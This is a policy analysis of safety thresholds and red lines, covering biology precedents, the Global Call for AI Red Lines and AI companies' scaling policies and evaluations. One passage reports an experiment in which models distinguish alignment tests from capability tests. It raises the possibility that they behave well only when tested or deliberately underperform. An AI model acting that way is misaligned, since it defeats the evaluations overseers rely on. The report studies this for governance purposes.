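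Knowing the threshold may not be enough if staying on the safe side is expensive. *Sensitivity of collective action to early-warning signals of shifting climate tipping points*, a follow-up by Hurlstone, White and Newell with 750 people, found that every group reached a known threshold that required half of its money, but only 64 per cent reached one that required three-quarters. The paper also cites earlier evidence that groups contribute more when the threshold is uncertain than when there is none, so an uncertain threshold seems to encourage some restraint, though often too little.

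### What carries over to AI

If every AI company knew that training a model beyond a particular size would cause a disaster that ruined the company along with everyone else, each would have a selfish reason to stop just short of that size. But if the danger point could be anywhere in a wide range, each further step adds a little risk that everybody shares and brings a profit that the company keeps. Fear of an unknown danger point is therefore unlikely to hold companies back by itself.

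The experiments also show a weakness in the case for focal points. Groups with an uncertain threshold could agree on a conspicuous target such as 150 or 200, but no such target held, because a player who fell short of it suffered only a small increase in a shared risk. A line drawn at a guessed place therefore needs a separate penalty for violating it. Barrett and Dannenberg give the example of the Montreal Protocol, the ozone treaty, which restricts trade with countries that don't join. With a penalty like that, each country's decision depends on the agreed line, and it knows exactly where that line is.

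AI differs from the game in other ways. One player's extra chips could make up for another's missing ones, but a single AI developer may reach the danger point however careful the rest are. On the other hand, only a few companies build frontier models, and they can watch one another for years, which is closer to the repeated game than to the single round at Magdeburg. The students also knew that a catastrophe would cost them at least €10, even when the exact loss was uncertain. Companies and governments disagree about whether AI could cause a catastrophe, so the Magdeburg results do not show that uncertainty about the harm is unimportant for AI.

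How much a line would help depends on what the developers want. A company that would stop if its rivals did mainly needs an obvious place to stop and a way to check that the others have stopped. A company that would race ahead as soon as its rivals stopped would ignore even a clear line if crossing it carried no penalty. Nobody knows which description fits the leading companies better, and the answer may differ between them.

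### Recombinant DNA

Biologists have more experience than AI developers in drawing safety lines for dangers that nobody has observed. In the early 1970s, they learned to join DNA from different organisms, producing what they called recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the bacteria might escape and spread cancer, and Berg postponed the experiment.

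In July 1974 Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists everywhere to hold off on two kinds of experiment. One was giving bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make new toxins. The other was joining DNA from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself inside bacteria. They acknowledged that their concern was about a potential risk that nobody had demonstrated. As far as anyone knows, scientists complied.

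About 140 people, most of them scientists, met in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre in California, to decide what should replace the moratorium. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched them to four levels of containment, from ordinary good practice to sealed laboratories kept at low air pressure so that nothing drifts out. They also recommended using bacteria too weak to survive outside the laboratory, which would limit the harm if the physical barriers failed. A few experiments, such as copying DNA from the most dangerous pathogens, remained off limits. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, issued similar detailed rules for the scientists it funded.

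These limits turned out to be much too strict. NIH scientists reported in 1979 that mice did not become infected when fed or injected with weakened bacteria carrying the DNA of a mouse tumour virus. The NIH began relaxing its rules that year, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed little special containment. In the meantime, the rules had inconvenienced researchers. In 1978 a Harvard team travelled to a high-security laboratory at Porton Down, a British military research centre, to try to copy the human insulin gene, but found that it had copied rat insulin by mistake. Still, American regulators approved insulin from engineered bacteria in 1982, so the delay to medicine was probably short.

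Several conditions made the line easier to hold. Few laboratories could do the work, most depended on public funding, and scientists had to publish their results to get credit for them. Little money was at stake in 1974. Most importantly, a researcher could tell before starting whether an experiment was on the list, and further research could show whether it belonged there. Frontier AI has few developers too, but they have enormous sums at stake and do not have to publish what they find.

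Asilomar's participants dealt with accidents and largely left deliberate misuse aside. The feared cancers were never a serious danger, so nobody can say whether the moratorium would have prevented a disaster if they had been. The strongest lesson is that scientists accepted a line based on a guess partly because they expected it to move, as it did once they had evidence.

### Gain-of-function research

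In gain-of-function research, scientists give an organism a new or stronger property. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, changed the H5N1 bird flu virus so that it could spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Supporters argued that such work helps scientists recognise dangerous strains in nature. Critics replied that an accident with a virus like this could start a pandemic.

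This time the government drew the line, after safety lapses in its own laboratories. In the summer of 2014, a laboratory at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and workers found forgotten vials of smallpox on the NIH campus. In October, the White House paused new funding for experiments that scientists could reasonably expect to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more harmful to mammals or more easily spread among them through the air.

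Scientists soon disagreed about what this covered. To test a vaccine against MERS, for example, researchers wanted a version of the virus that would make mice ill, and making one could count as increasing the virus's harm to mammals. The NIH later said the pause had halted 21 projects and that it had made exceptions for ten. In December 2017 the government replaced the pause with case-by-case reviews of projects likely to produce a virus that could spread widely among people and make them severely ill. In Kaplow's terms, it had moved further from a rule towards a standard.

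The new definition did not settle the argument. In 2021 American politicians and officials disputed whether the NIH had paid for gain-of-function research on bat coronaviruses in Wuhan, China. In one experiment there, mice became sicker with an altered virus than with the original. Critics called that a gain of function in the ordinary sense. The NIH answered that the work fell outside its definition because nobody had shown that these bat viruses could infect people. Each side could be right by its own definition, and Schelling thought this kind of noise could obscure a focal point.

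In May 2025 President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" until a new policy was ready, and gave his science office 120 days to write it. The order lists seven outcomes, such as making a microbe resistant to useful drugs, but covers them only if the research could have "significant societal consequences", a phrase it does not define. By July the NIH was moving to suspend dozens of projects, including some on tuberculosis. Scientists who study drug resistance in tuberculosis sometimes grow resistant bacteria on purpose, so a broad reading of the order would cover ordinary work on a disease that kills more than a million people a year. The September 2025 deadline passed without a new policy.

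The limits on gain-of-function research have been harder to apply than the 1974 moratorium, mainly because the limits depend on what an experiment is likely to produce, whereas Berg and his colleagues named kinds of experiment. Scientists often do an experiment because they don't know what it will produce. Developers have much the same difficulty when they try to forecast what a new AI model will be able to do. Limits on funding for gain-of-function research also don't cover scientists who don't need the government's money.

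### Mirror life

Many of the molecules of life come in two mirror-image forms, like left and right hands. Living things build their proteins from left-handed amino acids, while the sugars in their DNA are right-handed. A mirror bacterium would have all of this reversed. Nobody has made one, but chemists can already make mirror versions of some proteins and short pieces of DNA.

In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria could be extraordinarily dangerous. The immune system recognises microbes largely by the shapes of their molecules, so it might not detect mirror bacteria or be able to break them down. The viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect them. Mirror bacteria could not digest much ordinary food, but some nutrients, such as glycerol, have no left- or right-handed form. If the bacteria could live on these, they might spread through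 soil, water, plants and animals with little to stop them.

The group included people who had hoped to make mirror cells, among them Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist at the University of Minnesota who gave up her project to build one. The group had no mirror organism to test, so they reasoned from what biologists know about immunity and ecology, and set out the details in a 299-page technical report. They thought making a mirror bacterium was at least a decade away. They recommended that nobody create one unless compelling evidence shows it would be safe, and that funders not fund research aimed at creating one.

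"No mirror organisms" is about as simple a rule as "no gas". It bans one distinct kind of thing, so nobody has to measure how dangerous a particular mirror bacterium is. People would also give up little by following it, since no patient or company depends on mirror bacteria. Mirror life is therefore perhaps the best current example of where people can draw a line early without losing much, which makes it a partial answer to Collingridge's dilemma.

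The difficulty is deciding how far short of a living mirror cell to draw the line. Mirror molecules are useful in themselves, because the body's enzymes cannot easily break them down and a drug made from them could last longer. The 38 scientists did not want to stop work on these molecules. The debate in 2025 and 2026 has therefore been about research that could help make both useful molecules and a mirror cell, above all research on the mirror ribosome. Ribosomes build proteins in a cell. A mirror ribosome could make large mirror proteins far more cheaply than chemists can by joining short pieces together, but it would also remove one of the main obstacles to building a mirror cell.

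Scientists who want to restrict mirror ribosomes argue that once someone is close to making a living cell, the remaining steps may be easy enough for many laboratories to take. Their opponents answer that a ribosome in a test tube cannot reproduce, and that a ban would give up useful drugs to prevent something that may never happen. Both arguments are reasonable, and the choice depends on how difficult the later steps are, which nobody knows. Agreement on the final line has narrowed the dispute to a few kinds of research, though the uncertainty remains. AI has no agreed final line, because many companies are openly trying to build the systems that others want to forbid.

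### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The most prominent attempt to get governments to agree on such lines for AI is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which campaigners launched in September 2025 during the UN General Assembly. More than 300 public figures signed it, including 12 Nobel laureates and ten former heads of state and ministers. They urged governments to agree on international red lines by the end of 2026, with "robust enforcement mechanisms". They wanted the lines to be clear and verifiable, to build on existing treaties and companies' voluntary promises, and to apply to every provider of advanced AI.

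The signatories did not say what the lines should be. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, one of the organisers, explained that naming a specific line would probably have killed the project. Even the core team was unsure of the wording, and he thought some versions would have done more harm than good. He wanted negotiators to settle the details. This was a sensible way to collect signatures, but Schelling's argument depends on everybody having the same focal point in mind, and 300 people can support "red lines" while each imagines different ones.

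The campaign's organisers tried to be more specific that December at the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and law that was held in London that year. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* reports on a private session there, in which 76 experts from 16 countries discussed possible lines. Their discussions produced seven areas of concern:

- manipulation and children's safety
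- loss of human control over AI
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- cyberattacks
- AI control of critical infrastructure, such as power grids
- autonomous weapons and military escalation
- human rights and justice

The participants came closer to agreement on these areas than on the specific lines, which The Future Society notes gathered notable support but not full consensus. Some of the lines would make good focal points. A ban on AI systems that can launch nuclear weapons by themselves is as simple as "no gas", and governments have their own reasons to want it. A ban on releasing systems with "superhuman persuasion" is closer to "some gas", because somebody would have to decide what level of persuasiveness is too high and for how many people.

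Participants also discussed an outright ban on AI systems that update their own weights as they run, because such a system might improve faster than people could monitor it. Like other precise lines, this one could miss the danger. For example, a company's AI agents could design its next model while their own weights stay fixed. Participants recognised that AI systems already help improve other AI systems, so any limit on how far this may go would look arbitrary.

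For weapons of mass destruction, several participants preferred to ask courts to apply the existing treaties banning biological and chemical weapons to AI. Jackson and colleagues treat these bans, along with the one on anti-personnel landmines, as models for AI red lines, since they forbid a danger outright instead of managing it. Schelling's work gives a reason to expect that extending existing bans would be easier than starting afresh, because negotiators tend to settle on a conspicuous precedent even when it has little legal force. But these treaties were written for states and weapons, so a court would have to decide when a general-purpose chatbot has given too much help with making a weapon.

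Participants in London strongly agreed on requiring independent experts to test models before release. Many thought red lines would be symbolic without technical means of checking compliance. They also broadly agreed that small steps through existing laws, government purchasing rules and alliances were more realistic than an ambitious treaty. This was a considerable retreat from the campaign's call, about ten weeks earlier, for a worldwide agreement with robust enforcement. The retreat was probably realistic given the rivalry between the United States and China, but small steps do little about developers in countries that refuse to take part.

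Governments have so far agreed on much less than the Call asked for. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, 27 countries and the European Union signed a statement saying they would work to identify the thresholds at which AI risks become severe, but they did not set any. Some governments have since acted alone or with their neighbours. The EU, for example, banned nudification apps, but these cause a different kind of harm from the catastrophes that most concern the campaigners.

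*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of 19 countries and the EU, none of which is home to a frontier developer. By the end of July 2026, only 22 per cent of the relevant provisions were in binding law. The prohibitions covered uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as capabilities, so authorities would usually have to wait for misuse before acting. Outside the EU, none of these governments legally required developers to have their models evaluated. Schwab and colleagues argue that countries can fill many of these gaps at home without waiting for an international agreement on which capabilities to forbid.

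As of early December 2026, less than a month before the Call's deadline, governments have not reached such an agreement. The last major meeting on The Future Society's list of 2026 opportunities is the G20 summit in the United States on 14 and 15 December.

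## How have AI companies' capability thresholds worked?

While governments have argued about which lines to draw, AI companies have drawn some of their own, mostly capability thresholds. These work as *if-then commitments*, in which a company promises to have stated safeguards in place if a model reaches a stated capability. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first such policy that September. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve companies that have published these policies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft.

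Capability thresholds are attractive because people don't have to agree on when AI will become dangerous. Someone who expects it within two years and someone who doubts it will ever happen can both accept a promise that requires little until a model nears the threshold. A company can also keep building while it learns, which fits Collingridge's advice. But the promise depends on a test that can tell when a model has reached the threshold.

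### How an if-then commitment works

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* began by naming a capability, such as knowledge of biology that could help someone make a dangerous weapon. A usable description has to specify who gets the help and what they could do with it. One threshold in the current version (2026) is the ability to "significantly help" people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a chemical or biological weapon and use it to catastrophic effect.

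The company then has to find out whether a model can do this. Testers can't ask a novice to build a real weapon, so they use substitutes, such as questions about virology or harmless laboratory work that requires similar skills. The 2023 policy called for tests after every fourfold increase in *effective compute*, or after three months of improvements to a finished model. Effective compute combines the amount of computation used in training with the efficiency of the training method, so doubling both counts as a fourfold increase.

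Anthropic also wanted a warning by the time a model had one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach the threshold. A model that just escaped the warning would then need at least six times its effective compute to reach the threshold. If its successor had four times as much, the successor would still be short by a factor of 6/4, or 1.5, at the next test. This works only if abilities grow predictably with effective compute. A year later, Anthropic admitted that it could not confidently predict this growth with its techniques, and it dropped the sixfold buffer.

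Companies then match the capability with safeguards, which Anthropic grouped into AI Safety Levels (ASLs). ASL-2 covered the models of the time, and ASL-3 required stronger protection against misuse and theft of the model weights. Anthropic left ASL-4 and beyond largely undefined because it could not yet specify the right safeguards for models several generations away.

Finally, the company must pause if the safeguards are missing. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research centre GovAI, describes Anthropic's original commitment to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before a model reached the next level. In *Announcing our updated Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), Anthropic retained its commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards.

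That update also shifted the burden of proof by requiring Anthropic to make a positive case that a model was far enough from a threshold, so doubt counted against the model. Under an earlier version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, the company could deploy a model that had passed a threshold only if the ASL-3 safeguards were in place and a further check had shown that the model did not need stricter ones.

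Anthropic (2026) recalled in February that it had also expected rivals to copy the policy. It said it had seen the thresholds as moments when it could show its evidence to other companies and governments and ask them to act too. In Schelling's terms, it wanted the thresholds to become focal points for the whole industry.

### Three companies and one danger

A focal point has to look the same to everyone, and the companies' thresholds for cyberattacks do not.

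The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, has a "High" level for models that remove existing bottlenecks to scaling up cyber operations. A model could do this by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases such a model. A further level, "Critical", requires safeguards during development as well.

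The third version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, published in September 2025, sets a threshold at a model that gives enough help with high-impact cyberattacks to cause additional expected harm on a severe scale. Whether a model reaches this threshold depends on what attackers would do with it as well as on how capable it is.

Anthropic's scaling policy has no threshold for cyberattacks. The July 2026 version covers both known and new chemical and biological weapons, AI systems that might sabotage high-stakes work, and the automation of research. Anthropic deals with cyberattacks in a separate Frontier Compliance Framework, which it wrote to comply with a California transparency law. That framework sorts models into tiers.

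Whether a model crosses a threshold can depend on how the threshold is worded. Suppose a hypothetical model can carry out an entire attack on a poorly protected network, using old flaws that the owners never fixed, but fails against well-defended targets and finds no new flaws. On a narrow reading, it stays below OpenAI's High level. But if thousands of petty criminals could use it against clinics and town halls, the additional harm might be severe enough to cross DeepMind's threshold.

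The other model finds and exploits new flaws in well-defended software, but each success costs $200,000 in computing time. OpenAI would probably rate it High. DeepMind could reasonably conclude that it adds little harm, because the few buyers who could afford it are mostly governments that already employ people with the same skills. Neither model would cross a cyber threshold in Anthropic's scaling policy.

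Words such as "severe" also leave each company room to interpret its own threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored twelve companies' policies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Every company scored below 25 per cent on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Most scored near zero on commitments to look for unidentified dangers, a weakness one would expect from Bostrom's urn.

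Some variety in how companies word their thresholds is useful while nobody knows which wording works best. But when one company says its model has crossed a threshold and another says its own has not, outsiders cannot tell whether the models have different capabilities or the companies just define the threshold differently.

### Why tests leave doubt

Even a well-worded threshold needs a test with a clear result. For a few years, quick written tests were enough for biology, because a model that scored below experts was unlikely to be much help with a weapon. But models then began to pass these tests. Luca Righetti, writing for METR (2026), notes that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 beat 94 per cent of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities. A passing score can't rule out danger, but it doesn't establish it either, because answering questions about laboratory work is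 much easier than doing it.

Harder tests run out too. METR measures a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person takes, that the model completes half the time. It pays professionals to do most of its tasks and times them, runs the model on each task six times, and fits a curve to the results. The curve has the form

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the model's chance of success, t is the time a person needs, h is the time horizon and β determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half. For an invented model with h = 16 hours and β = 1, the chance of success is 80 per cent on a four-hour task and 20 per cent on a 64-hour one.

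In March 2026 METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos* puts the model's estimated time horizon at at least 16 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks would take a person 16 hours or longer, so METR had little evidence of how the model performs on tasks that long. When METR added the model to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* in May, it warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. If a company had set a threshold at 24 hours, METR could not have determined whether the model had crossed it.

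The choice of statistical method adds further doubt. In a note for METR (2026), Alexander Barry found that most reasonable changes to the method lower the recent time-horizon estimates at 50 per cent success, and that many raise those at 80 per cent. The time horizon is also only a proxy for danger. METR's tasks are mostly tidy software problems that a computer can score, and AI agents do worse on messier work.

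Testers can also fail to bring out what a model can do, which is called under-elicitation. In a review of its first year under the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that some of its tests had left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or make several attempts and keep the best. A model that solves a problem on one attempt in ten will solve it at least once in ten independent attempts about 65 per cent of the time (1 − 0.9^10). An attacker who can recognise a working answer can therefore get much more out of the model than a tester who tries once. Tools that customers add after release can widen this gap.

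Models may also be able to tell when they are being tested. In November 2026 METR's *Notes* described an experiment in which Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend, and 36 capability tests. Recent models were increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because a setting looked fake or a task looked like bait. A model that can do this might behave well only during alignment tests, or deliberately do badly on capability tests. The experiment does not show that models do either, but it makes reassuring test results harder to trust.

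### The wet-lab trial

A better way to test whether AI helps novices with laboratory biology is to give it to some of them and see how they do. Anthropic supported an extensive "wet-lab" trial, which took place in a working laboratory instead of on paper. Anthropic did not name the trial or publish figures in its account, but the description fits the largest public trial of this kind, which the research organisation Active Site ran in the summer of 2025.

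*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 76 to use the internet without AI chatbots. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety filters switched off. Over eight weeks, the participants attempted tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus in the trial was harmless. They had a fully equipped laboratory and a list of goals, but no instructions or human help.

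Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 per cent) completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 per cent). A difference this small could easily arise by chance (P = 0.759). Luca Righetti, who helped run the trial, reports that the result surprised most of the experts and forecasters who had made predictions.

So few people finished that the trial could not settle much. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates is 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are consistent with AI cutting a novice's chances by three-quarters or more than doubling them. With groups of this size, the researchers would probably have detected a rise from 6.6 per cent to about 22 per cent. They would more likely than not have missed a doubling to 13 per cent, although a doubling in the number of novices who can make a virus would matter a great deal.

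Partial progress looked more worrying. In cell culture (keeping human cells alive and growing), 69 per cent of the people with AI succeeded, against 55 per cent of those without. The AI group also got further at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked. Pooling all the tasks, the researchers estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. They devised this analysis after seeing the results, so it is weaker evidence than the main comparison. But the AI group did better at many steps with no gain in finished work, which is the pattern Schaeffer and colleagues' example of a ten-part answer would show just before a jump.

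The trial's results also reflected the participants' skill with AI as much as the models' abilities. About 40 per cent of participants with AI never uploaded a photograph to ask what had gone wrong, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. More practised users might have done better, but the models often gave incorrect genetic sequences and recommended the wrong materials, which practice might not have prevented.

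Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. By the time Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, companies had already replaced the models they tested. Righetti recommends running such trials about every six months, rather than for every release, to check whether the quick tests are still a good guide. The trial cost $1.9 million, which he thinks is affordable, but it took four people more than a year. He adds that his plan works only where a company can tighten its safeguards after release, so it would not help with a model whose weights are already public.

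### The zone of ambiguity

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that its models now passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly. It could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but it could not make a strong case that the risk was high either, and the wet-lab trial had not settled the question. Anthropic called this a "zone of ambiguity". It had expected the crossing of a threshold to be more or less visible, but as models approached the thresholds, its staff were unsure whether they had crossed them.

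Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research raised a similar problem. In the same month, the company determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed this threshold, but admitted that ruling this out was getting harder and relied on judgements "more subjective than we would like".

The policy did handle the doubt about biology as intended. According to TechRepublic's *Anthropic Future-Proofs New AI Model With Rigorous Safety Rules*, Anthropic had not shown that Claude Opus 4 passed the threshold for stricter protection, but could not rule it out, so it released the model in May 2025 with ASL-3 safeguards. These included classifiers (separate programs that screen users' questions and the model's answers for dangerous content) and tighter security around the model's weights. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company started preparing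 the safeguards when its previous model did not yet need them, because it expected its next models to come closer to the threshold.

Acting on doubt was fairly easy here because Anthropic could still sell the model and described the safeguards' burden on its operations as reasonable. It would have been much harder if the required response had been to stop.

Anthropic could decide to protect its own model because it could not rule out danger, but it found that this uncertainty was a weak argument for asking competitors and governments to do the same. The thresholds therefore produced much less agreement about AI risk than the company had hoped.

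### What version 3.0 changed

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy with version 3.0, which it described as a comprehensive rewrite. Besides the ambiguity, Anthropic cited a turn in American politics towards competitiveness and growth, and said safety had won little support in the federal government. It also said that some of the safeguards needed at the higher levels might be impossible for one company to provide. It pointed to a report by RAND, an American research institute, that found that security good enough to stop the most capable states from stealing a model's weights was "currently not possible". Anthropic could have defined the higher levels to be easy to meet, but thought this would defeat their purpose.

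Anthropic's new policy separates what the company plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The stricter measures are now mostly recommendations for the industry, and Anthropic no longer promises to follow them on its own. The new policy calls for a "strong argument" that the danger is contained, rather than listing required controls for each level as the old one did. In Kaplow's terms, this is a move from rules towards standards.

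Anthropic's commitment to pause became conditional on its competitors. It applies to "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or will soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind, it will delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument for safety. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay as needed to match their standard. Neither commitment would apply if several companies were close together and at least one was careless, which may be when a pause matters most.

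Anthropic must also now publish a Frontier Safety Roadmap, with goals on which it publicly grades itself, and a Risk Report every three to six months on its models' dangers and the protections in place. If it justifies going ahead largely by arguing that rivals' models pose similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to guard its public mission, must approve the report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a highly capable model and omits information that a safety researcher would need.

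The reports have at least given outsiders something specific to criticise. In May 2026, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's report from the previous February did not adequately support its conclusion about automated AI research. Part of the evidence was a survey about use of the model, which METR found nearly useless for judging the overall risk because of its small sample and the framing of its questions. Test results were meant to trigger fixed responses under the old policy, but under the new one the company decides what to do when outsiders publish objections to a weak argument.

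Anthropic revised the policy four more times by July. Version 3.1, in April, clarified that the company may still pause even when no commitment requires it to. Version 3.2 let the trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers, and version 3.3 reworded the threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

The threshold for automating AI research caused the most difficulty. A model crosses this threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automation. Version 3.1 of the company's policy specified that "doubling" refers to progress itself, not to researchers' productivity. For example, if effective compute normally grows ninefold in a year, doubling the speed of progress would fit two years' growth into one, an 81-fold increase (9 × 9).

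Version 3.4, in July, addressed a case in which progress would have slowed to threefold a year without AI's help, but AI keeps it at ninefold. Anthropic decided that this would not cross the threshold because progress would not be accelerating. That is a defensible reading of a threshold meant to catch runaway self-improvement, but it means a company could depend heavily on AI for its research without crossing it. Anthropic acknowledged that the threshold had been difficult to define in practice.

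### Can a company bind itself?

Critics of the rewrite object that Anthropic withdrew a promise it had asked people to trust. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the change broke promises many people had relied on when making important decisions. Some people may have taken jobs at the company, or argued that it needed less regulation, partly because it had promised to stop if its safeguards fell short.

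Earlier changes at Anthropic had suggested that the limits could move when a model came near them. In October 2024 the company decided that a model reaching the original threshold for copying itself and operating independently should undergo more tests instead of getting stricter safeguards. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for each safety level before building models that needed the level below. On 14 May 2025, about a week before it released Claude Opus 4, it removed protection against theft by sophisticated insiders from the security standard the model had to meet.

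Anthropic gave a reason each time. In the last case, it argued that the threat came from large numbers of people getting round the model's safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal the model. That reason is plausible, and companies need to be able to correct early mistakes in their policies. But when a company sets its own limits and benefits from loosening them, outsiders find it hard to tell whether a change corrects a mistake or abandons a commitment. Stelling and colleagues found the same problem across the industry, where some commitments had weakened without a clear justification.

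Defenders of the thresholds argue that they changed what companies did. Anthropic says its policy pushed it to develop its classifiers. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months, and some companies now use similar classifiers against biological weapons. California, New York and the EU have since begun to require developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks. Nobody can be sure how much of this would have happened anyway, since a company whose chatbot helped with a biological attack would face ruin with or without a policy. Still, a safeguard is likely to get more money and attention if it has to be ready before a valuable product can go on sale.

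The defenders also argue that a promise to stop even if others continue may be worthless or harmful. If Anthropic paused while others went on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and Anthropic would lose its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic had warned in earlier versions of the policy that it might revise it if rivals did not make similar commitments. OpenAI's framework likewise lets it adjust its requirements if another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards.

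This is a good argument for making a promise conditional, but a weaker defence of having first made a promise that many people took to be firm. It also depends on the company's own view of its rivals, and every developer can point to another it considers less careful. The students in Barrett and Dannenberg's experiment were in a similar position, since they faced no penalty for breaking their pledges.

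The record is therefore better evidence about safeguards that a company can adopt easily than about those that would seriously hurt its business. Anthropic put ASL-3 protections in place when it was unsure whether they were required, and the burden was manageable. It rewrote its commitment to pause before reaching the capability levels at which a pause might have been very damaging to the company, so it is unknown whether it would have paused.

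Companies could commit to more than they do now without waiting for better science. Of the twelve companies that Stelling and colleagues scored, Anthropic had the highest overall score, 34 per cent, for its policy before version 3.0, and the median was 18 per cent. A company that adopted the best practices already found among the twelve would have scored 54 per cent. The scores measure written commitments rather than conduct, but a regulator can enforce only written commitments.

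California law now allows fines of up to $1 million each time a large developer violates its own published framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is still unclear what counts as a violation, and a developer that finds a commitment too burdensome can still rewrite it before breaking it.

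## Can a limit rest on expected harm, computing power or prediction error?

Companies' capability thresholds are hard to compare because each company writes its own and runs its own tests. A numerical limit would be easier for outsiders to check, if people could agree on what to measure. Governments already measure the computation used to train a model. Researchers have also proposed measuring the harm a model is likely to cause, or the errors it makes when predicting text.

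### Expected harm

A capability threshold rests on a usually unstated judgement about risk. A company that considers it too dangerous to help science undergraduates make a pathogen must have some idea of how many would try, how often they would succeed and how many people would die. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung argued in 2024 that companies should state this judgement openly as a risk threshold. For example, a company might promise that its model will not raise the yearly chance of a billion-dollar cyberattack by more than one percentage point.

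Because such estimates are still unreliable, they recommended using risk thresholds to set capability thresholds, then relying mainly on those. They also thought regulators, rather than companies, should ultimately decide how much risk is acceptable.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, tried to work out the link between capability and harm. They wanted a common minimum that auditors could apply to every company, while any company could still set itself a stricter limit. For cyberattacks, they divide the danger into routes that attackers can take. For each route they multiply the number of attempts in a year (N), the chance that an attempt succeeds (P) and the harm done by each success (h):

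expected harm = N × P × h

They do this once for a world without AI help and once for a world with it, then add up the differences across all the routes. The total is the extra harm that AI causes in an average year.

Suppose criminals make 10,000 attempts a year by one route, 1 per cent of them succeed and each success costs $2 million. The expected harm is $200 million a year. If AI raises the success rate to 1.5 per cent, it adds $100 million, for a total of $300 million. If AI also makes attacks so cheap that criminals try twice as often, the total is $600 million, which is $400 million more than without AI.

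A regulator with a limit of $250 million would approve the model on one assumption and reject it on the other, and no laboratory test can settle which assumption is right. Testers can measure how well a model breaks into a practice network, but the number of attempts depends on how many criminals use the tool and what else they could do with their time. Nobody has measured those factors for a model that is not yet on sale.

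The success rate is also sensitive to small changes in the estimates behind it. An attack usually has several stages and fails if any one of them fails, so Anterola and colleagues multiply the chances of the separate stages. A second way through a stage improves the attacker's odds. If a fake email works 25 per cent of the time, an unrepaired flaw works 20 per cent of the time and the two are independent, the chance of getting in is 1 − (0.75 × 0.8), or 40 per cent. Five stages at 40 per cent each give an overall chance of about 1 per cent, while five at 43 per cent give about 1.5 per cent. In the example above, that increase makes a difference of $100 million a year, yet a small test could easily miss a change of three percentage points in a stage.

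The model also accounts for how a company releases its system, which a bare capability threshold does not. Anterola and colleagues multiply the harm by an exposure number. It equals 1 when anyone can use the system through the company's own computers. It is lower when only approved customers can, and it may be higher than 1 when the company publishes the weights, since people can then copy the system and strip out its safeguards. If limiting access to approved customers cut exposure to 0.2, the extra $400 million would fall to $80 million. A company could then release a capable system only to some people, which suits skills such as finding software flaws that defenders also need. The evidence for these multipliers is the weakest in the calculation.

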